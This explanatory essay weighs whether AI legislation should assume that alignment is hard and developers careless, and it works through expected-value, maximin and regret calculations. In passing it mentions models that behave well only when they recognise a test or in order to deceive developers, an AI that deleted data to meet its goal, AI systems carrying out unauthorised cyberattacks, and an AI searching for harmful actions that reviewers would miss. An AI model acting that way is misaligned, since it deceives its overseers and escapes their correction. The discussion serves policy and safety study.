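# Should AI policy assume that alignment is hard and AI organisations are incompetent, in case neither is true?

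## How hard alignment is and how competent AI organisations are

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is very capable and people can no longer easily supervise it. Researchers do not know how hard this will be for the systems that AI companies hope to build next, and nobody knows how carefully those companies will do it. Governments have to write rules in the meantime, and some people argue that they should assume the worst on both counts, because too little caution could be catastrophic while unnecessary caution would do little harm.

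A member of the United States Congress that convenes in January 2027 faces this choice in practice. Democrats will hold both chambers, and more than half of voters said in an exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their vote. Yet Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found that it was still unclear what form any AI legislation would take. One option is to leave things roughly as they are. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors who assess safety. Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligence", the usual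 term for AI that exceeds human intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Other bills fall in between. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Kennedy's proposal beside the Sanders ban and a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley; Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on any of them. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for requiring developers of the most advanced models to follow a risk framework (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). A legislator can hardly choose among these proposals without some view of how hard alignment is and how well the companies will handle it.

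### Why researchers disagree about the difficulty

Developers train a modern AI model's behaviour instead of writing it line by line. Ben Garfinkel described two steps in *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, a talk he gave in London in May 2023 for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Developers first feed a model a huge quantity of material from the internet, and the model learns to imitate the abilities on display there, including some that nobody asked for. Then they give it feedback, rewarding some responses and discouraging others. The first step takes 90–99% of the computation, according to Alexander Saeri's write-up of the talk, *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*. The feedback mostly changes when and whether a model uses an ability, and the ability itself can remain. A model is misaligned when it uses its abilities in ways that people do not want.

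Faults in a weak model are manageable because someone can read the output, spot the fault and train it away. This is harder when the model knows more than the person reading. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares this to chess, where a grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves but a novice has very little chance of spotting a grandmaster's.

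Evan Hubinger (2025), who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, divides the difficulty into two problems in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He uses "outer alignment" to mean overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, where nobody can supply the right answer to train against. Inner alignment is the problem of making a model behave well for the right reasons, so that it keeps doing so in situations nobody can check. For example, a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test would look aligned during the test but not afterwards.

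Optimists do not deny any of this. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer, for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that he had quit a safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough because models absorb a good understanding of human values from human text, and because new models improve on old ones in small enough steps that developers can fail many times and learn from it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also counts on improving safeguards step by step, but he told Transformer that developers were still working "on easy mode" because their models were not yet really superhuman.

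Two people can therefore look at the same well-behaved model and draw opposite conclusions, because they disagree about whether the step past human ability will resemble earlier steps. Evidence from a model that has not passed human ability cannot settle this directly. The essay *How difficult is AI alignment* reports no consensus and treats difficulty as a scale.

### What "hard" could mean

Anthropic splits that scale into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. Its examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which a written set of principles replaces some of those ratings. In that case, catastrophe from a safety failure is very unlikely, and the main dangers are misuse, disruption from automation and shifts in power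 between countries. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, and preventing it requires a substantial scientific and engineering effort, which can succeed. In the pessimistic scenario, the problem is essentially unsolvable because people cannot control a system broadly more capable than themselves, so they must not build one.

Anthropic attached a plan to each scenario. If alignment is easy, it would help to speed up beneficial uses and turn towards the structural risks. If alignment is moderately hard, it would look for safe training methods and spread them. In "medium-easy" versions of this scenario, refining Constitutional AI would help a lot. In "medium-hard" ones, the most promising approach is mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what a model is computing from its internal workings. If the problem looks insoluble, Anthropic says that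 it would gather the evidence and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems. It also describes a "near-pessimistic" version, in which the world might halt AI progress while researchers work on safety.

According to the document, the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. This matters a good deal to a legislator because both kinds of scenario would produce a run of good results.

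Chris Olah, also of Anthropic, drew a graph whose scale of difficulty runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in theoretical computer science. Hubinger thinks alignment could still be as hard as Apollo, but somewhat doubts that it is as hard as P versus NP. Readers commenting on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay that borrows Olah's scale, pointed out that the comparison is ambiguous. It could refer to the total effort, measured in something like person-hours, or to the kind of effort. Early builders of steam engines had the great advantage that they could watch one break and build another, whereas a problem that allows only one attempt may be deadly even if it takes few person-hours.

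Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for many years, measures difficulty in time. Aligning a powerful AI is difficult, on his definition, if it takes "two years longer or 50% more serial time, whichever is less" than building one without trying to align it. Serial time is the time that work takes when one stage has to wait for another, so that hiring more people does not shorten it. As a formula, alignment is difficult when

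extra time ≥ the smaller of (2 years) and (0.5 × the time of the project that skips alignment).

In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) treats alignment as difficult if a careful project would take at least 50% longer than a reckless one, or two years longer, whichever is less. He expects the delay to come from extra code, extra testing and not being able to do everything the fastest way. The comparison assumes that both projects have the same ideas and similar computing power, and that the careful one hurries where it can while keeping its chance of success above 25%, which is a low standard of safety.

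By this measure, alignment could be easy in theory but difficult in practice. The measure also depends on competition, because a six-month delay is a nuisance to a developer with no rivals but an enormous sacrifice for one that is three months ahead. Whether the delay is fatal therefore depends on how the developer responds.

### What competence consists of

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes the technical facts (the "problem profile") from a civilisation's capacity to respond to them (its "competence profile"). Competence in his sense includes making new levels of capability safe, forecasting how much risk a development carries, and holding development back when safety requires it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, likewise treat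 organisational risks as a separate category, alongside malicious use and the race between developers.

An AI organisation here means a company that builds frontier AI or, where stated, a public body that tests or regulates one. Its competence consists of four abilities.

A competent AI organisation has to notice danger. Garfinkel distinguishes tests of whether a model has an extremely dangerous ability from tests of whether it is inclined to use that ability. An organisation needs both kinds of test, as well as staff who consider whether an odd result is a warning before they dismiss it as a glitch.

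An AI organisation has to contain its tests. Testing whether a model can break into computers requires giving it tools and a target, and the barriers around the test must hold even if the model is better at the task than anyone expected. This risk became real in 2026, when AI models carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

The organisation then has to report the results honestly. Researchers pass a finding to managers, who pass it to regulators, customers and investors, and at each stage somebody may have a reason to soften it. An outside auditor who sees the raw results can bypass some of these stages.

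Last, it has to stop even when stopping would put it at a disadvantage. Carlsmith calls the wider version of this "capability restraint" and devotes a later essay to it, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. An organisation shows this ability if it stops when a rival is close behind, the money is already spent and the evidence of danger is ambiguous. Pausing a model that nobody wants to buy is much weaker evidence.

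An organisation can have some of these and lack others. One that notices every problem but never stops work is no safer for noticing them. Competence also depends on the difficulty of the task, since care that would be ample for a steam engine could be far too little for the Apollo programme.

### Four cases

Putting the two unknowns together gives four cases, with the caveat that both are really matters of degree.

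If alignment is easy and AI organisations are careful, known alignment methods work, and developers apply them, check the results and fix any faults before continuing. Society would still have to deal with misuse, lost jobs and concentrated power, but it would not lose control of AI systems.

Alignment may be easy while organisations are careless, in which case a solution exists but somebody fails to use it. The steam-engine essay describes a scenario in which a leading developer knows how to align a superintelligent system but skips the work because it fears that a competitor will build one first.

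If alignment is hard and organisations are careful, developers run into a problem that their methods do not solve, but they notice, say so and hold back. The outcome depends on whether they get enough time to solve it and whether everyone else holds back too.

When alignment is hard and organisations are careless, the warning signs are subtle and the people who could notice them are in a hurry. A developer may miss the danger, or find it and carry on. The problem would be difficult even for a competent organisation, and every organisational weakness makes it harder to solve.

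Only the first of these is the benign world, in which ordinary methods and the care that organisations take voluntarily are enough. The case where alignment is easy but organisations are careless therefore belongs with the hard world, because what they actually do fails to keep the system aligned.

The benign world requires both easy alignment and careful organisations, so it can't be more likely than the less likely of the two. Suppose, for illustration, that a legislator is fairly confident of both and gives each an 80% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of the benign world is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that alignment is hard, organisations are careless, or both. If they are linked, the chance of the benign world could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

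### Cases that action decides

In his talk, Garfinkel sorts the possibilities differently, by whether people's actions will change the outcome. In a "bumper" scenario, named after the rails that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter, catastrophe almost certainly does not happen. In a "shipwreck" scenario, called a "waterfall" in his slides, it almost certainly does. In a "tightrope" scenario, which lies between the two, the danger is real but careful action can prevent catastrophe.

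He argued that people who work on catastrophic risk should mostly behave as if they were on the tightrope, even if they think it improbable, because it is the only scenario in which their work matters. This is persuasive as advice about where to direct research, but it applies less well to law. A researcher who prepares for the wrong scenario loses some time, whereas a statute binds everyone in all three scenarios, and in the bumper scenario it burdens people who don't need the protection.

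In Garfinkel's account, which scenario we are in depends on how much protection the world needs. Protection can come from better safety knowledge, better defences such as monitoring and reliable shutdown, or constraints on developers, and more of one can partly make up for less of another. We are in the bumper scenario if weak constraints are enough, and in the waterfall scenario if only implausibly strong ones would be. He said it was unclear how extreme the protection would have to be.

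So the four cases do not correspond one-to-one with his three. If alignment is hard and the organisations are careless, the result could be a shipwreck, or a tightrope if a government can make the organisations careful. His list of things that raise or lower the risk includes both the general competence of leading institutions and the competitive pressure on them.

### Strict and light policy

Light policy, such as the September accord, leaves decisions about pace and safety mainly to developers, who go ahead unless they decide to stop. It can include published safety plans, voluntary audits and promises to the government.

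Strict policy is designed for a world where alignment is hard and AI organisations are incompetent. The state may enforce a slowdown, require a licence like those many countries require for drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors, or insist on proof of safety before training continues. The strictest policy proposed in Congress is a ban on superintelligence. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must wait until it has shown that going ahead is safe, and someone outside the company judges whether it has.

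Much of what Congress is considering falls between the two, and a bill's title is a poor guide to how strict it is. A compulsory risk framework is fairly light if each company writes its own and assesses its own compliance, but much stricter if a regulator can reject it. For a kill switch, the main detail to check is who has the authority to order its use.

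## The argument for planning on the pessimistic assumption

Legislators have to vote on these bills even if they cannot tell whether alignment is hard or whether AI companies are careful. The robustness argument is a way to choose without answering either question, by comparing two mistakes: imposing strict policy when alignment is easy and companies are careful, and leaving developers to themselves when neither is true. If the first is a nuisance and the second is a catastrophe, legislators should vote for strict policy even if they think it will probably prove unnecessary.

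The argument has five premises.

1. Nobody knows whether we live in the hard world or the benign one.
2. In the hard world, light policy risks a loss that nobody can reverse, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI.
3. In the benign world, strict policy costs little, and people can later make good what it costs.
4. In the hard world, strict policy makes catastrophe less likely.
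5. Governments can relax strict policy once they learn that the danger is small.

The premises depend on one another. A restriction that does little harm in the benign world is still not worth adopting if it does nothing in the hard one, and the small harm becomes a large one if nobody ever lifts the restriction. How likely the hard world has to be for the restriction to be worthwhile (the break-even probability) depends on the size of the losses.

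### A rule for researchers and a rule for governments

Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, makes a similar argument about alignment research. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to lead to either existential catastrophe or massive benefits, with little room for anything in between. Researchers who reject an alignment scheme that would have worked delay safe AGI, which he considers a comparatively small loss, but trusting a scheme that fails could accidentally produce an unsafe AGI, a loss he calls astronomically large. So, all else equal, he would rather researchers rejected some good schemes than trusted a bad one.

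He assumes that only two outcomes are possible, in which case the only thing worth improving is the chance of the good one. If AGI could instead turn out in many ways, some excellent and some merely decent, a researcher might reasonably accept a scheme that was quick and probably good enough.

The argument also depends heavily on "all else equal", as one of Worley's own examples shows. He asks whether researchers should assume that an AGI will have a mind. Assuming that it won't looks safer, because methods that work on an AGI's algorithms and behaviour should work with or without a mind, while methods that reason with a mind fail if there isn't one. But he expects the safer-looking methods to fail for another reason. People who optimise for a measure of something tend to improve the measure but lose what it was meant to track. In French colonial Hanoi, officials paid a bounty on rat tails,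 so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Worley thinks that developers who select for whatever looks aligned will make a similar mistake, and he recommends the riskier assumption that an AGI will have a mind.

The lesson that a cautious-looking option is worth little if it probably won't work can be applied to laws, even by those who doubt his view of AI minds. One difference is that when a researcher rejects a good scheme, others are still free to try it, whereas a government that bans a line of development rules it out for everybody.

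The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, makes the case for governments planning on the pessimistic assumption. He relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. He thinks the rule suits a new technology that carries a real risk of catastrophe and whose costs and benefits nobody can quantify. He offers California's proposed SB 1047 as a step in the right direction. The bill fell well short of a ban and would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models.

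Maximin is hard to apply because strict policy has a worst case too. For example, a pandemic might kill billions of people when AI would have supplied a vaccine if nobody had slowed it down. If both policies could end in catastrophe, maximin may not settle which is better, and the legislator has to consider how likely each catastrophe is. Tokson accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the benefits it would impede probably outweigh the harms.

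### What would make the premises false

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), would reject premise 1, that nobody knows which world we are in, because they think the evidence has already settled the matter. They want to stop the development of superintelligence because they expect it to kill everyone, not as a hedge in case alignment is hard.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the same ignorance but conclude that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates of AI risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes their objection that there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions". Tokson replies that rough estimates are possible because each step towards catastrophe has some precedent. AI already beats people at chess and Go. One AI system, trained to sort data quickly, deleted it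 all because that was the quickest way. Humans and invasive animals have driven many less capable species to extinction.

Analogies this loose can't give a reliable probability for the hard world, but the robustness argument only requires that world to be likely enough to take seriously. Ignorance alone doesn't justify strict policy, because a legislator who knew nothing about the two worlds also wouldn't know the downsides of strict policy in either.

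Premise 2 is that light policy in the hard world risks something irreversible. This would be false if people could see AI systems going wrong and correct them in time. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) writes that engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and change it until it works. He thinks humanity probably survives if this method works for alignment. But it might fail, because a sudden jump in ability could leave no second attempt, or a model could behave well in order to deceive its developers.

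People can also hide faults from themselves. Wentworth imagines a software company that rewards its developers for reducing the error messages on a manager's dashboard. The developers stop the program from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers have as much trouble as before. He thinks training a model on human ratings does something similar, because it favours faults that the raters overlook. Other faults appear too slowly for tests to catch. The harm from leaded petrol took decades of large-scale use to show, so nobody could have seen it in a laboratory test.

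These are reasons why light policy could fail without warning, but they don't show that the failure would be permanent. Large organisations have always hidden problems, and humanity has survived. Wentworth's explanation is that humans were hard to wipe out with only twentieth-century abilities. Premise 2 therefore depends on how powerful AI becomes as well as on how hard it is to align. People can recover from the damage done by a misaligned system if they can still switch it off.

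Much of the dispute is about premise 3, that strict policy does little harm in the benign world and that the harm can be undone. The usual defence is that a slowdown delays the benefits of AI without destroying them. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, call "now or never" a false dichotomy, because humanity can take its time and still have superintelligence later. To the objection that people will die waiting for cures, they answer that superintelligence would kill the same people anyway. That answer works only in the hard world, because in the benign world superintelligence could have saved those people, and later cures can't bring them back. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reverses the title of their book, writing that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

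The blogger Scott Alexander makes a remark that sounds much like premise 3 in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which presents "AI 2040: Plan A", a proposal by the AI Futures Project's forecasters for the United States and China to jointly control the pace of AI development. He writes that if AI is on course to bring only a few nice innovations in the 2040s, then he is wrong about everything and none of it really matters either way.

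Some of his readers thought it would matter. One objected that slowing AI down would delay those innovations too and make the world worse for no reason. Another said that if people had slowed AI down a decade ago, there would be no AlphaFold, the system that predicts the structure of proteins. A third thought a slowdown need not affect narrow systems of that kind, but the second reader doubted that a slowdown back then would have spared AlphaFold. Readers also worried that officials hunting for illegal data centres might go after the wrong people, and that whoever controlled the pace of AI might exploit that power for profit. A reader on the other side argued that slowing down would mean a few more years of problems that society already puts up with, which seemed small next to a much higher risk of extinction.

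Alexander's remark is easier to defend than premise 3 because he was imagining a world of modest progress. A ceiling on AI's abilities does little harm if AI was never going to reach it, and one reader who doubts that AI will transform the economy was willing to accept a ceiling for that reason. But the world could also be benign because AI becomes extremely powerful and alignment proves easy, and then a ceiling would hold AI back when its benefits would be greatest. Alexander himself, in the same essay, calls blocking technology "historically one of the worst possible bets".

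Premise 4, that strict policy lowers the risk in the hard world, would be false if governments could not enforce the policy, or if it slowed careful developers while careless ones carried on elsewhere. Alexander lists several dangers of going too slowly. An agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties have. The New START nuclear treaty, for example, expired in 2026 after a suspension in 2023. One side might hide some chips and train a dangerous military AI on them. Better chips and algorithms might eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware of the kind a university owns, and by then neither side could trust the other to comply. The world would also still face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats that AI might have helped reduce.

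One form of backfire risk is that a failed slowdown could leave the world worse off than no slowdown. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would happen 25 times faster if the slowdown deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. At those speeds, a year's change might take a couple of weeks or as little as a day. Nobody can know such figures in advance, so they deserve little weight, but it is reasonable to worry that chips and ideas could pile up during a slowdown and then all come into use at once. Someone who thinks this likely could firmly believe that alignment is hard and still vote against the slowdown.

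Premise 5, that governments can relax the policy later, is false if they cannot tell that the danger is small, or if they can tell but keep the rules anyway. Anthropic has warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. A regulator who takes this warning seriously may never see results good enough to justify loosening the rules.

Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. Séb Krier has similarly complained that Plan A fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) insists that the opposite is true, and Alexander reports that the plan's forecasters would recommend going faster if their calculations called for it. Still, two governments and their inspectors would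 have to agree to the change, and they may be less flexible than the forecasters.

The ability to change course later can also be a reason to start with light policy. *Radical Optionality* recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while governments acquire the information and legal powers to regulate competently if that becomes clearly necessary. One of Alexander's sceptical readers similarly promised to support some international agreements if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10% or unemployment above 20%, or created security threats much worse than those so far.

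Whether to start with strict or light policy depends largely on which mistake could be corrected in time. A government that loosens too late loses some years of benefits, including any lives and discoveries that depended on them, but if alignment is hard, a government that tightens too late may lose everything. This favours starting strict, provided that the danger is irreversible and that strict policy would have reduced it.

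### Where effort does the most good

Another common argument for planning for the hard world is about where effort does the most good. Wentworth tells researchers that trial and error will be enough in the easy worlds, so people who want to improve humanity's chances should mostly work on the worlds where it fails. One forum commenter extended the idea to policy, arguing that the default course seems fine if alignment turns out to be easy, at least as far as alignment goes, but that decisions that change the course matter a lot more if it turns out to be hard. The commenter concluded that thinking about the hard case is valuable even if misalignment is fairly unlikely.

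The leverage argument is a good guide for someone deciding what to work on, but it does not always support pessimism. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, supposes that as alignment research advances, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Extra research does the most good in the steep middle, where the odds are about even, and very little where catastrophe is 1% or 99% likely. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should therefore work on scenarios worse than they expect, while someone who thinks it more likely than not should work on scenarios better than they expect.

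The leverage argument also omits the downsides of strict policy in the benign world. Like Garfinkel's advice to act as if on the tightrope, it can help researchers choose a project, but a legislator who votes for licensing also has to consider the products and research that licences would delay if the danger was small.

Another forum comment shows how easily people confuse deciding for themselves with deciding for everyone. It compares a 5% risk of catastrophe from AI to a 5% chance that your plane will crash, which would make anyone try to avoid boarding. But a passenger who refuses to board gives up only their own journey, whereas a legislator who grounds the airline decides for everyone with a ticket. Grounding it might well be right, but to show that, the legislator has to compare the lives at risk with the journeys lost, and the argument from leverage omits the lost journeys.

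A legislator can still consider leverage when deciding which bills to study hardest or where public research money would do the most good. Even then, a small chance of disaster isn't necessarily the top priority. A reader replied to the plane comparison that if AI also had a 50% chance of making the next few decades chaotic and high-stakes, it might be better to concentrate on that.

### Designing for the worst case

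Engineers have a further reason to assume the worst, which Shlegeris explains with cryptography. A cryptographer designing a private messaging system assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message. This assumption doesn't have to be realistic, because a system that keeps messages private on a tapped line will also do so on an untapped one, while the reverse does not hold. Alignment researchers sometimes do likewise. For example, they may develop a training method on the assumption that nobody can read a model's inner workings, so that they have an alternative if that turns out to be true.

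Planning on the pessimistic assumption suits some rules. An auditor who designs a test to catch a cheating model loses little if the model turns out to be honest, just as encrypting a line does little harm if nobody is tapping it. The approach suits a slowdown much less well, because a slowdown holds AI back just as much when the assumption is wrong and there is no catastrophe to prevent.

Shlegeris thinks people often confuse the different reasons for worst-case thinking, and admits that he had recently done so himself. Mary Phuong, who discussed the essay with him, suggested asking separately when to believe that things will go badly and when to focus on the worlds where they do.

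The pessimistic assumption is reasonable when there is an adversary. If an unaligned AI is searching for a harmful action that ten human reviewers will miss, it is not reassuring that most possible actions are harmless. Training is different because it is not aimed at producing a dangerous model. The risk there depends on how common dangerous models are among those training might produce. If half of the possible models were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about even. Ryan Greenblatt, who also discussed the essay with Shlegeris, added that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans, which is a more ordinary reason for pessimism.

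Like leverage and cryptographic caution, the number of things that could go wrong is a reason to focus on bad outcomes even without predicting them. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the team that labels an AI's training data and poison the data. But he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible, so it is worth some people's time to block them individually.

How to answer someone who finds a pessimistic assumption far-fetched depends on the reason for making it. If there is an adversary, the answer is that the adversary is searching for the far-fetched case. If the reason is that most possible models are dangerous, the two sides should argue about how many are. If the assumption is a design standard, its defender can grant that it is unlikely and keep it anyway, unless it makes the problem impossible to solve. A legislator who hears that a bill "assumes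 the worst" should ask its sponsor which of these reasons applies.

### Believing it and acting on it

People who handle guns learn to treat every gun as loaded, without believing that every gun is. The habit has almost no downside, so the difference between the belief and the working assumption hardly matters. It matters a lot for strict AI policy, because the two can lead to different laws. Someone convinced that alignment is hard and AI organisations are incompetent has no reason to consider what society would lose from a ban if neither were true, but someone who thinks this unlikely and wants protection against it does. That person should first look for protection with smaller downsides.

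In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that someone could logically put the chance of ruin at 10% and hold that only a global moratorium could reduce it, but that he didn't know anyone with that view. He said that Yudkowsky and Soares were arguing for something else, and that he himself preferred a "kitchen sink" approach over betting everything on one measure. Bostrom, however, writes that some people think a risk much lower than near-certain doom, such as a one-in-ten chance of annihilation, would warrant an indefinite moratorium. So the strong form of the robustness argument has supporters, but Yudkowsky and Soares, two of the best-known advocates of a ban, are not among them, because they base their case on confidence that the pessimistic assumption is true.

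Treating the working assumption as a belief also distorts the evidence. Suppose researchers raise their estimates of the danger to be safe, the agency that collects those estimates adds its own margin, and a legislator who has resolved to assume the worst adds another. Nobody could then say how likely the danger is or notice if it became less likely, so the government would not know when to relax its rules. Researchers should give the estimates they believe, and the legislator should add the caution once, where voters can see how much was added.

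## When caution is worth its price

A legislator might vote for strict AI policy just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Whether insurance is worth buying depends on the premium and how much of the loss it would cover. For strict policy, it also matters whether the policy could itself cause a disaster. The example below uses invented numbers for these three factors, only to show how the answer changes when one of them does.

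### A worked example

Suppose a catastrophe does 100 units of harm. In the hard world, it has a 60% chance of happening under light policy and a 30% chance under strict policy. In the benign world, it never happens. Strict policy does C units of harm in both worlds because it delays products and research. Call the probability of the hard world p.

Light policy has an expected loss of 60p, since there is a 60% chance of losing 100 if the world is hard and nothing to lose if it isn't. Strict policy has an expected loss of 30p + C. So strict policy is the better choice when

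30p > C

and the break-even probability is C/30.

If C is 2, the break-even probability is 6.7%, so someone who gives the hard world a 10% chance should vote for strict policy even though they expect it to be unnecessary. If C is 20, the break-even probability is 67%, and even someone who thinks the hard world is slightly more likely than not should vote against. Two legislators who agree about how hard alignment is and how careful the companies are can therefore still vote differently if one thinks a slowdown would be a nuisance and the other thinks it would be ruinous.

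The size of C is meaningful only if we know what the 100 stands for. If it is the death of everyone alive, and the legislator counts losses in lives, a C of 2 is as bad as about 160 million deaths. If it is a disaster that kills a million people, the same C is as bad as 20,000 deaths. A policy that an advocate calls "cheap" compared with extinction may therefore be very harmful by any ordinary standard.

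### Strict policy that backfires

So far the benign world has been perfectly safe. But strict policy could cause a catastrophe there that would not otherwise have happened. A government that controls the most powerful AI might use it to stay in office for good, or two countries might go to war over a disputed inspection. Let b be the chance of such a catastrophe in the benign world. It adds 100b(1 − p) to the expected loss from strict policy, which is now worthwhile only when

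30p > C + 100b(1 − p).

Solving for p gives a break-even probability of (C + 100b)/(30 + 100b). With C at 2, this is 12.5% if the backfire risk, b, is 2%, and 30% if it is 10%. Small values of b matter so much because a 2% chance of losing 100 is an average loss of 2, which equals C.

The law professor Cass Sunstein made a broader version of this point in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). Strong forms of the precautionary principle tell governments to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein called them "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all. The formula avoids this paralysis by comparing the sizes of the risks, but somebody has to estimate b. Anyone who wants the government to act on a danger that nobody can measure has little basis for dismissing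 backfire risk as speculation.

The 30% chance of catastrophe under strict policy in the hard world already includes the risk of backfire, so there is no separate term for it. If a slowdown collapsed there and all the accumulated chips and ideas came into use at once, that chance might be 50% instead. If it were above 60%, strict policy would be a bad choice even if it had no other downside.

### Who would enforce it

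A cut from 60% to 30% also assumes that the policy is enforced well. Suppose instead that inspectors check the wrong things, and the best-known companies fill in forms while a less scrupulous one trains its model elsewhere, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 60% to 55%. Assuming no backfire risk, strict policy is then justified when 5p > C, and with C at 2 the break-even probability rises from 6.7% to 40%.

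| Cost of strict policy (C) | Cut in risk in the hard world | Backfire risk in the benign world (b) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 points | 0 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 30 points | 2% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 30 points | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 5 points | 0 | 40% |
| 2 | 5 points | 10% | 80% |
| 20 | 30 points | 0 | 67% |
| 20 | 5 points | 0 | none |

In the last row, no probability of the hard world is high enough to justify caution. Even if that world were certain, caution would give up 20 to gain 5.

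People who make the robustness argument are often pessimistic about companies but not about government agencies. Agencies also have deadlines, rivals and embarrassing results, and they may depend on the companies for information and staff. A legislator who assumes that developers are careless and inspectors are excellent is being selectively pessimistic, and both assumptions favour strict policy. Consistent pessimism has mixed implications for strict policy, because careless developers make the pessimistic scenario more likely but careless regulators make strict policy less useful in it.

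In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who object to acting on speculative estimates, argue that "nonproliferation" policies would be hard to enforce. These policies limit who can obtain powerful AI, and include licences, export controls and bans on releasing models for anyone to download. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that malicious developers can ignore a licensing law, and that monitoring data centres will become less practical as training gets cheaper. They also argue that such policies could backfire. If regulation leaves only a few models on the market, a flaw in one of them exposes every product that relies on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

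These objections are strongest against attempts to keep a technique secret or control it for decades. They are weaker against a rule for the few companies that train the largest models, because their data centres are too big to hide easily. But a sponsor who promises a 30-point cut in risk should be able to explain who will find violations and what will happen when they do.

### Three ways to decide

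Expected value needs a figure for p, and the attraction of maximin, the rule that Tokson recommends, is that it doesn't. Another rule that works without probabilities is minimax regret. Regret here is the difference between the loss from the policy you chose and the smallest loss you could have had in that world, and the rule is to choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. The two rules disagree when C is 20 and there is no backfire risk:

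| | Loss in the hard world | Loss in the benign world | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light policy | 60 | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| Strict policy | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |

Someone who wants to minimise the worst loss picks strict policy, because its worst loss is 50, compared with 60 for light policy. Someone who wants to minimise the largest regret picks light policy, because it is at most 10 worse than the alternative (in the hard world), while strict policy can be 20 worse (in the benign world). Strict policy has the better expected value if p, the probability of the hard world, is above 67%.

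Critics usually object that maximin ignores everything except the worst case. In the example, a policymaker using maximin would choose strict policy at any cost up to 30, as would one who maximised expected value and was certain of the hard world. The maximin choice would be the same if the hard world had a one-in-a-million chance.

Defenders of maximin therefore limit where it applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting John Rawls, offers a choice between two options. One will bring you either $100 or a bullet, and the other will bring you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, taking the $50 seems sensible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists Gardiner's four conditions for using the rule:

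- nobody can say with any confidence how likely the outcomes are;
- the people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rules out could end in something unacceptable;
- the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The second condition amounts to premise 3 of the robustness argument, that strict policy has little downside. This is plausible when C is 2 but much less so when C is 20. The story of the bullet and the slap on the wrist also fits AI rather badly, because strict policy doesn't guarantee a tolerable outcome. In the hard world of the example, it still leaves a 30% chance of catastrophe.

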